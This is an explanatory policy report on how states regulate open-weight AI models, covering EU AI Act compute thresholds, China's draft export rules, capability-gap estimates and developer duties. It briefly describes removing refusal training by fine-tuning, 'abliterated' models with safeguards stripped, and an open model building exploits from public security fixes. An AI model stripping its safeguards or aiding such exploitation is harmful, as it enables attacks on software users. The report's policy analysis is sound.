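# How governments control access to open-weight AI models

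## Open-weight models and the points at which a state can act

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how strongly each part of an input affects the output. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers run the model on vast amounts of text and gradually adjust the weights to improve its predictions. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, has 320 billion weights, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Training a model of that size takes a great deal of money and computing power. Running the finished model takes far less, and anyone who has the weights can do it.

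Most of the strongest models are closed. The developer keeps the weights private and customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can watch the traffic, ban an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to download. Some companies have moved between the two approaches. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, OpenAI closed its main line of models with GPT-3 but published the open gpt-oss family in 2025, while Meta went from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark.

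Open-weight models give users less than the common label "open source" suggests. Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild it, under a standard licence that lets anyone change it and pass it on. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many open-weight releases leave out the training data or the training code, so a user can run and alter the model but cannot reproduce it from scratch. The OECD's *AI openness*, an article on the organisation's primer for policymakers, treats openness as a spectrum because a developer can open or withhold the code, documentation, data and weights separately. For a government worried about misuse, the weights matter most, because they let a stranger run the model and change it.

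Someone with downloaded weights can run the model on a private machine or a rented server, sell access to it, or pass on copies of the files. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, such as a company's own code or texts in a language the developer neglected, to change its behaviour. In practice, a model's size limits where it can run. According to @IT, Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is too large to run locally, so most people will use it on someone else's servers. Smaller models catch up fairly quickly, however. In August 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best performance from a year or less before, according to its running list *Open-weight models*.

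### Why publication cannot be undone

The developer of a closed model can fix a fault in the one copy that every customer uses. Once a model's weights are published, each download is a complete, working copy that its owner can keep on a disconnected machine or pass to others. These copies keep working even if the developer deletes the files from its own page. Monitoring for misuse, blocking users, improving safeguards and withdrawing a model all depend on controlling access, so a developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body.

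Neither the safeguards inside a model nor its licence terms reliably prevent misuse. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but this behaviour is stored in the weights, so further training can remove it. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change. Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used the models anyway.

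A government or developer that wrongly holds a model back can release it the next month, but it cannot undo a mistaken release. This is why most of the strong tools work before or at publication.

### Benefits, risks and marginal risk

Cost is the easiest of the claimed benefits to check. AISI priced a long simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It estimated the same run at $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far in the attack. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI did not run the open models through their developers, so its real costs may have differed.

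Privacy and independence are harder to value in money. A hospital or a defence ministry can run an open model on its own machines without sending records to a foreign company, and no supplier can alter or discontinue that model. Open models also help researchers, because some safety work, including part of AISI's own, requires looking inside the weights. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the wider economic benefits of open-weight models and argued largely by analogy with open-source software, whose economic value is better documented.

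Cyber attack is the risk with the most direct evidence. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders use the same models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main download site for open models, in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried closed models, but their safeguards could not distinguish its request from an attacker's and blocked it. It used a GLM model instead. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concludes that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. His critic Papadatos responds in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which a hospital cannot do. Both may be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has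 engineers who can deploy a new model during an attack and few hospitals do.

Experts disagree more about biology. The OECD article classes misuse in biology and chemistry as possible but uncertain, for want of evidence. Özcan and colleagues, citing the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, an expert review that the UK government coordinated, see broad consensus that future models will probably give significant help to motivated people of average expertise, including with new pathogens. Sceptics reply that making a biological weapon is far harder in practice than attacking software. The dispute is over how much of the difficulty lies in knowledge, which a model can supply, and how much in laboratory work, which it cannot do. There is no such doubt that models can produce abusive imagery, above all intimate pictures of people who never consented. Making these images does not take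 the best model, so the gap between open and closed models gives victims little protection.

Governments weigh such dangers by marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what closed models and existing tools such as search engines already make possible. The size of that risk depends on the baseline. GLM-5.3 added no new ability compared with closed models, which could already find and exploit software flaws. But closed models run under supervision, and a customer who abuses one can lose access, so the release did make a similar ability available without supervision. Compared with GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, it added only the improvement between versions. A regulator who always uses the most recent open model as the baseline will find each increase in risk small, and may approve a long series of releases that together add a large one. The OECD article calls this the "boiling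 frog" effect and recommends that marginal risk be only one part of an assessment.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models affects any such judgement, and how long defenders have to prepare. Analysts mostly measure it by finding when a closed model first matched an open model's score on a test. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. That lag equals 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had estimated a three-month lag in October 2025, so by its estimates open models had not been catching up.

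The newest figures come from machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis whose scale stays the same over time. On 3 December the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points, a level that Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

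Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and none has yet. Figures from release day therefore show the lag at its smallest. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

Officials have examined cyber skills more closely than other AI capabilities. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released that February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks in which a model must carry an attack through many steps. GLM-5.2 got about as far in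 these as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

It also warned against projecting its result forward, since two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April 2026 and the data did not show when open models would make similar ones. A test of Kimi K3 later that month supported this caution. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which lets an attacker run any code, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The result is preliminary and rests on a small set of tests.

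By October, the estimated gap on cyber tasks had grown slightly. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis by Barry, placed GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's earlier estimate was four to seven months, but AISI and Epoch use different tests, so the change may reflect the tests as much as the models. The choice of test can even change whether the gap is larger on cyber or on capabilities overall. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with a model four months older on cyber tasks but with GPT-5.2, six months older, on capabilities overall.

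All these numbers may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that testers often run open models through outside hosts, whose versions may perform worse than the original, which could make the gap look larger than it is. Forecasts of a nine-month lag, such as the one in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (November 2026), describe what tighter American restrictions might do to Chinese developers, and nobody has yet measured a general lag that long this year. Most measurements from 2026 put the lag at three to seven months, with cyber towards the upper end.

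### One model from training to use

A model passes through four stages before reaching a user, and a state can put pressure on a different party at each stage.

| Stage | Whom a state can reach | Tools | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Chip makers, data centres that rent out computing power, developers of closed models | Export controls on chips, limits on rented computing power, measures against copying from closed models | Developers with enough chips of their own |
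| Release | The model's developer | Duties to test and report, export licences for weights, voluntary codes | Developers abroad with no business in the state's market |
| Hosting | Download sites and cloud providers | Duties on hosts, pressure to remove a model | Hosts abroad, and anyone who already has a copy |
| Use | Public agencies, their contractors, companies | Bans on use, warnings and guidance | Private users running their own copy |

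While Z.ai was training GLM-5.3, foreign governments could restrict only what went into it. One input is computing power, which Chinese companies get from their own data centres and have also rented from others elsewhere in Asia. Another may be the output of closed models. American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of relying on distillation, which means training one model on another's output, and several of the laboratories deny it. The United States has since tightened its rules on rented chips. The change cannot affect GLM-5.3, but Z.ai has delayed upcoming releases as a result, according to a Reuters report relayed by Tom's Hardware.

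At the release stage, a state can act on the developer. Some laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which developers have legal duties. A state could also require an export licence, a government permit to send a listed technology abroad. For a Chinese developer, that state would be China. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was voluntary, and the company used it for evaluation with vetted security partners. It then published the weights under the MIT licence, a standard software licence with hardly any conditions. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) still judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai had released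 the model without meaningful safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI had also met little resistance from the open models it tested earlier in the summer.

Those two weeks were the last period in which anyone could have stopped the release, and government testers have trouble working that fast. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were due. It had finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after that model came out. The British and American institutes reported sooner on Kimi K3, on 23 July, four days before the planned publication of the weights, but they had no power to prevent it. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models leaves out open ones.

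Once the weights are public, a state can act through the companies that store and run them. Developers usually post their files on Hugging Face, and cloud providers run popular models for customers who lack the hardware. These companies may be outside the developer's country. In the OECD's data for April 2025, the United States, China and France led in developing open-weight models, while the providers with the largest offerings were in the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore. A government with no power over Z.ai may therefore have power over a company that serves Z.ai's model. If that company stopped serving the model, customers who rely on the service would lose access, but people who had already downloaded the weights would keep their copies.

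A state's remaining option is to act on the users. It can forbid its own agencies to run GLM-5.3 and write the same condition into its contracts. It can try to extend the ban to private companies, which the White House hinted in late July 2026 it might do with Chinese models. It can also warn people about the model and let them decide. A ban is easiest to enforce where someone already keeps records, as procurement offices and cloud providers do. If an engineer runs a downloaded copy on an office machine, the developer, the host and the state have no record of that use.

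## How rules decide which models they cover

A law on AI models has to distinguish companies like Moonshot AI from a student who trains a small model for a course. Lawmakers have mostly drawn this line using quantities that a developer can estimate in advance, above all training compute. A model's capabilities would be a more natural basis, but nobody can fully measure them until training is over, and the tests for them go out of date quickly. The choice of quantity matters because a rule can cover a model under one measure but not under another.

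### Training compute

Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on two compute thresholds, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain. Under the lower one, the Commission normally treats a model as "general-purpose" if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can produce text or speech, or make images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters (essentially its weights), so this threshold covers quite small models. A chess program that took 10^24 FLOP to train would not count, because it can only play chess.

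The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which gives its developer further duties to assess and reduce the model's dangers. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may then argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to drop the classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable, and it can change the threshold itself. The Commission's guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

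Elsewhere the usual figure is ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10^26, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026). SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful models, uses the same number, as did an American export rule of January 2025, which the government withdrew that May. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the export rule counted later fine-tuning towards the total but not the work of collecting and preparing data. China's Ministry of Commerce, MOFCOM, proposed 10^26 as one of several tests in a draft of 16 October 2026, and said it had drawn on international practice.

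One of the two ways the Commission accepts for estimating training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission's example for Nvidia's H100 chip assumes a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, of which the chip achieves half. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days and 10^26 in nearly eight months.

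The other way starts from the model. For a large language model of the simplest design, the Commission gives the approximation

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations per weight. This version of the formula applies to "dense" models, which use every weight for every token.

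### Why size and compute diverge

Many large models, including Kimi K3, use a different design called mixture of experts. The developer divides much of the network into small blocks, the experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. The other experts sit idle until a token arrives for which the router selects them. All the weights take up memory, and all of them can store something the model has learned, but only the active ones cost arithmetic on a given token. The formula therefore needs active parameters in place of the total:

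FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens, and the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active for any one token. The estimated training compute is 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12), or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the EU's systemic-risk threshold but falls below every 10^26 threshold. A dense model with the same number of parameters and the same training text would need 24 times as much compute, about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and would exceed all of these thresholds.

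*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a real model, shows the same effect at a smaller scale. It has 80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active, and the main stage of its training used 17.5 trillion tokens. That comes to roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is enough to make it general-purpose in the EU but only about one-thirtieth of the threshold for the systemic-risk presumption.

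Kimi K3 is close to the invented model. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and a router that picks 16 of 896 experts for each token. The card does not give the number of training tokens, so outsiders cannot calculate the total training compute. But K3 would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens, fewer than the much smaller AliceAI model processed in its main training stage, so it almost certainly meets the EU test. It would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

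ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI's estimates, reports that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 training operations by 20 October 2026, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25. It says mixture-of-experts designs are popular in China partly because computing power is scarce. These designs let a laboratory with few chips build a very large model and activate only a small part of it at a time. A test based on training compute therefore makes such a model look weaker than it is.

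Better model designs also weaken a fixed compute threshold, because they let developers reach the same capability with less training compute. Moonshot AI claims that K3's architecture gives about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, Kimi K2. If that is right, training the new design with 10^25 FLOP gives about the same capability as training the old one with 2.5 × 10^25, but the legal threshold depends on the number of operations used. The Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability.

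| Rule | Test | Invented model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose | More than 10^23 FLOP, and produces language, or images or video from text | Yes | Yes |
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Yes, 1.8 × 10^25 | Almost certainly |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | No | No, on current estimates |
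| US export rule of January 2025 (withdrawn) | 10^26 FLOP or more, closed weights only | No | No |
| China's draft | Any one of: 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters, global top ten | Yes, by size | Yes by size, but its weights are already public |

### Size, rank and revenue

China's 2-trillion-parameter test covers models that the compute tests miss. By Epoch AI's count, as ChinaTalk reports it, four Chinese models released since mid-2024 are large enough: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. By a common naming convention, the last name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters with 95 billion active, which nearly matches the invented model. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, said in September that it plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

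Regulators can check an open-weight model's size more easily than its training compute, because anyone who downloads the weights can count them, while compute estimates depend largely on what the developer discloses. But size is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. GLM-5.3 is skilled at cyberattacks, yet it has less than a sixth of the weights that the Chinese test requires.

GLM-5.3 might still meet the draft's third test, which covers models at a "global leading level". MOFCOM defines this as ranking in the world's top ten in public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms. The ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised skill, how often customers use the model, safety, training efficiency or something else. MOFCOM names no ranking body, and existing ones often rank models differently. ChinaTalk points out that a high place on one narrow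 list could therefore be enough, and that counting usage could bring in weaker but popular models.

A strong model might easily qualify. Moonshot AI, for example, reported that Kimi K3 scored 91.2 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, ahead of all four closed models it was compared with. A company's own results would not meet MOFCOM's definition, but an independent ranking with the same order presumably would.

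News reports and legal analyses have described the Chinese tests differently. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) linked the size limit to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. According to ChinaTalk, a model is covered if it meets any one of the tests for size, compute or rank. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal reads the tests the same way in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), and describes important data as a separate test that can cover a model of any size. The draft exempts models in which important data make up no more than 0.1 percent of the training material, if the developer meets further conditions on security and on what the data contributed. The law firm's reading is more detailed and agrees with ChinaTalk's, so it is the safer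 one. On 17 November the firm still described the catalogue changes as a draft.

California's SB 53 sets thresholds for both computation and revenue. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, but reserves its heavier duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of paperwork, but it is an odd fit for open-weight models because a laboratory funded by investors could give away a very powerful model while earning little.

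### What counts as "open" or "published"

Whether a model is open can matter as much as its size in deciding which rules apply, and each government defines "open" differently. In the EU, models that qualify as "free and open-source" are exempt from some documentation duties. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it without paying, and its developer must publish the weights along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. The developer may keep the training data and code private, as many open-weight developers do.

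The licence conditions are stricter. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a new agreement once a product has a certain number of users. The Commission allows developers to require credit, to require modified versions to carry the same terms, and to include proportionate safety restrictions. A developer also loses the status if it offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows advertisements instead, but it can sell optional support.

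GLM-5.3's MIT licence easily meets these conditions, but Kimi K3's licence probably does not. The programmer Simon Willison reports that companies selling access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if their group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months. Willison (2026) notes that Moonshot calls the model "open weight" and does not claim it is open source. The question hardly matters for K3 in the EU, because the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

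Under the general US export regulations, model weights are outside the controls once they are "published", meaning the public can get them without restrictions on passing them on. The January 2025 rule covered only closed weights, as Faegre Drinker notes, so a developer could have left its scope by putting the weights online. Under the EU's 10^25 test, putting them online would have brought a developer with no earlier presence in Europe under the AI Act's duties, because uploading a model to a public download site counts as placing it on the EU market.

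China's draft rules exclude technology that is already public, whether through open weights or scientific papers. Kimi K3 exceeds the size limit but is exempt because its weights came out before the draft. A new model is not exempt when it is first released, because its weights are still private at that point. The draft promises easier licensing for open-source exports, but those exports would still be subject to the control. According to ChinaTalk, developers have an incentive to release large models quickly, before the rules become final.

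### When a fine-tuner becomes the provider

Thousands of people may alter an open-weight model after its release, and some will publish the result. The EU has to decide which of them count as a "provider", the AI Act's term for whoever is responsible for a model on the EU market. The Commission considers a modifier a provider if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its working test is whether the modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

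A company that fine-tuned the invented model would become a provider at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train it. Reaching that threshold by fine-tuning the whole model would take 10 trillion tokens, a third of the original training text. Fine-tuning it on 50 billion tokens of the company's own documents would use about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, one two-hundredth of the threshold.

Modifiers often do not know how much compute the original model took, as with Kimi K3, whose token count is missing. If they cannot estimate it either, the Commission sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. Under the first figure, someone modifying the invented model would become a provider after roughly 5.6 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion.

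Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the threshold must notify the Commission and take on the duties for such models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifiers currently reach the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

The test measures compute, and the modifications that worry safety researchers most use little of it. Removing a model's refusals, for example, takes far less than a third of the original compute. Under the numerical test, a person who does this and posts the result is not a provider, even though the altered model may be more dangerous than the original. The Commission could still rely on its broader principle, because it calls the one-third figure only indicative. The figure also applies to each modification separately, so three unrelated companies could each add a quarter of the original compute in turn without any of them exceeding the threshold.

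The original developer does not have the same leeway. The Commission treats all further training by the developer, or by someone acting for it, as part of the same model's lifecycle, so it all counts toward the model's total training compute.

### Designing around the tests

A developer can often stay under a compute threshold by changing a model's design. If the invented model activated 50 billion parameters per token instead of 100 billion, its training would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's presumption threshold, even though its total size would be the same. Laboratories already make such changes to save money, so a regulator would struggle to tell whether a developer was avoiding the rule or cutting costs. The Commission also accepts a good-faith estimate within 30 percent of the reported figure, so a developer that reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP might have used almost 1.2 × 10^25.

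Distillation creates a wider gap, because the Commission leaves out the compute that trained the parent model. Suppose a developer uses the invented model to generate 3 trillion tokens of training text, then trains a smaller model with 20 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including that text. Training the smaller model takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the text takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, since it needs only the first two of the six operations. The total is less than a fifth of the EU threshold, although the smaller model has benefited from a parent that took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the developer publishes the generated text, it doesn't have to count the compute used to generate that text either. The Commission's reason is that nobody can reliably tell public synthetic text from other public text.

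Parameter counts are simpler to adjust. ChinaTalk expects that laboratories could try to release models with just under 2 trillion parameters. A developer could cut the invented model to 1.9 trillion by removing some experts while keeping the same number active per token. It would spend the same amount on training, but the model would no longer meet the size test. It is uncertain how much capability the model would lose. A laboratory planning a model with 5 trillion parameters would have to abandon that plan to stay under the limit.

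EU rules also let a developer limit its duties by clearly ruling out distribution and use of its model in the Union. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in Europe, that company becomes the provider and takes on the duties, even though it had no part in training the model.

China's rank test is the hardest to avoid by changing a model's design, because a smaller or sparser model can still rank in a top ten. Developers will also find it hard to comply with, because the result depends on rivals' releases and, for usage rankings, on how much customers later use the model. An open-weight model can rise in a usage ranking only after people start using it, and by then its weights are public and outside the draft's scope.

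## Duties on developers under EU law and American state laws

Developers whose models meet one of these tests have duties such as writing documentation, running safety testing and reporting accidents. The European Union requires the most. Its AI Act sets basic duties for every general-purpose model and heavier ones for models with systemic risk, and it exempts open-weight developers from only some of the basic duties. American state laws mostly require published safety plans, and their thresholds exclude most developers that release weights.

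### What the open-source exemption lifts

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, lists four basic duties. A developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and give it to regulators on request. It must explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that want to build products on it. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting notices in which rights holders reserve the rights to their works. It must also publish a summary of its training material, using an official template. A separate article requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before putting a model on the market.

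A developer whose release qualifies as free and open-source does not have to write the technical documentation, give information to those building products on the model, or appoint a representative. The law firm Slaughter and May's guide, *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, explains that these developers are exempt because open models contribute to research and growth, and because publishing the weights, the architecture and instructions for use already makes a model fairly transparent.

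The EU's exemption for open-weight models works better for product builders than for regulators. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on developers' duties, the documentation for regulators covers everything product builders receive, plus the training process, data, computing resources and energy use. A developer can publish its weights without disclosing most of that additional information. The exemption therefore lifts the duty to document training compute, the figure that normally decides whether a model is too powerful to qualify. The developer must still notify the Commission if its model crosses the threshold, but a regulator who doubts its compute estimate has less to check it against.

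The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory for every open model. Recital 104, in the Act's preamble, explains that publishing weights does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright. A company that modifies an ordinary open model heavily enough to become its provider has to account only for its own changes and data.

The European Commission lets a developer verify users before they download the weights without losing the exemption, provided it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. If the developer collects personal data for any purpose beyond the model's security, the Commission treats that as a form of payment, which ends the exemption. Verification does little to limit access, however, because the licence must let every recipient pass the model on, and the first verified user can post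 it for everyone else.

GLM-5.3 has an MIT licence, which qualifies for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. If Z.ai used less than 10^25 FLOP to train the model, the basic rules require only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and the company does not have to appoint an EU representative for the Commission to contact. The exemption does not cover Moonshot's Kimi K3, which almost certainly exceeds that threshold.

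### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The exemption is based on transparency, but Recital 104 states that transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to exempt a model with systemic risk. Anyone can inspect the weights of such a model, but this does not make the model less useful to an attacker. The recital does not claim that open models are more dangerous than closed ones.

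A developer that crosses the compute threshold must meet all the duties from that moment, including those it was previously exempt from, even while it contests the classification. It risks a fine if it fails to notify the Commission.

The timing is worse for a model that falls below the threshold but that the Commission later designates because of its capabilities. The heavier duties start when the Commission notifies the developer. If the Commission designated GLM-5.3 for its cyber skills, Z.ai would have to start managing the risks of a model whose weights it had already released.

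### Which duties a developer can still meet after release

The table sets out the duties for open models and what becomes of each after publication.

| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for regulators and product builders | Lifted | Applies | Developer can still meet it |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Lifted | Applies | Developer can still meet it |
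| Copyright policy and training summary | Applies | Applies | Developer can still meet it, but cannot remove a work from existing copies |
| Model evaluation | None | Applies | Developer can still test, and so can anyone else |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | None | Applies | Developer can assess risks, but fixes reach only people who download a new version |
| Reporting of serious incidents | None | Applies | Developer can report only what it hears about |
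| Security of the model | None | Applies | Secrecy of the weights has gone |

Of the duties on developers, evaluation works best for open-weight models. AISI and CAISI could test the GLM models after release without Z.ai's help, and defenders learned from the results what to expect. But a test after release comes too late to hold the model back. Open-weight models are also harder to evaluate than closed ones. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of the EU's Code of Practice, developers are expected to consider the software that others may combine with a model and the computing power available to run it, as far as they can reasonably foresee both. The developer of a closed model largely controls these conditions, but Moonshot has to guess what strangers will do with fine-tuned copies of K3 on rented servers.

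Open release weakens the duty to mitigate risks the most. The Act requires mitigation throughout a model's life, but most of the usual responses depend on running the model as a service. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of a comparison of developers' safety policies, records that xAI may revoke accounts, temporarily shut down systems or notify the authorities. Only the last of these is possible for a downloaded copy. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of "abliterated" models, copies whose safety measures have been deliberately removed.

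The Code accepts that developers can hardly monitor open models after release, Özcan and colleagues note, and encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. The think tank also wants more money for safety techniques that could still work after publication, such as erasing dangerous knowledge from a model or making its safeguards hard to remove by further training. It describes both as early-stage and does not promise that they would stop a determined attacker. For now, the only reliable response to finding a serious danger in testing is not to publish the model.

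Developers can report only the incidents they know about. If a criminal used a hosted model to shut down a hospital's computers, the developer could search its logs. If he used his own copy, the developer might learn of it from the news, provided the hospital identified the model. The reporting duty covers harm that a model causes indirectly, so such an attack could qualify. The Commission has published a reporting template, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should encourage reporting.

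Under the Code, signatories protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them. For an open-weight developer, the duty therefore covers training and any wait before release, such as the two weeks for which Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3. This protection is useful because a thief who takes the weights early gets the model before defenders have had time to prepare.

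The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model the public can already download. The reasoning is that nobody gains much by stealing a model weaker than one that is free. Each strong open release therefore lowers the security that the Code demands of weaker closed models, including those from companies that release no open models. The rule works well if capability is a single scale, but the gap between open and closed models differs by skill, so the rule works badly for a closed model that is weaker overall but much better at attacking software.

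### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't specify how. Independent experts therefore drafted a Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Following the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding.

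Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. xAI had signed only the safety chapter and had objected to "overreach" in the rest, according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, claiming that it restricts innovation and that Europe is "heading down the wrong path".

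No Chinese developer was on the Code's first list of signatories, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai were all missing from the September 2026 list. Some signatories publish weights, including Mistral, OpenAI with its gpt-oss models, and Amazon, which makes the best American open model. But the strongest open models come from developers that have not signed. They could still sign, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code sets no deadline.

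Signing the Code mainly changes how a company proves that it obeys the law. The European Commission focuses on whether a signatory follows the Code, and it may reduce a fine to reflect commitments the company has carried out. It promised that during the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies, such as by comparing its own measures with the Code's item by item. The Commission warns these companies to expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

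Signatories have an easier way to show compliance, but the Commission can still find that they fell short. Article 53 gives a "presumption of conformity" only to developers that meet harmonised European standards. Regulators will assume that those developers comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the benefits of signing when it writes that signatories enjoy this presumption.

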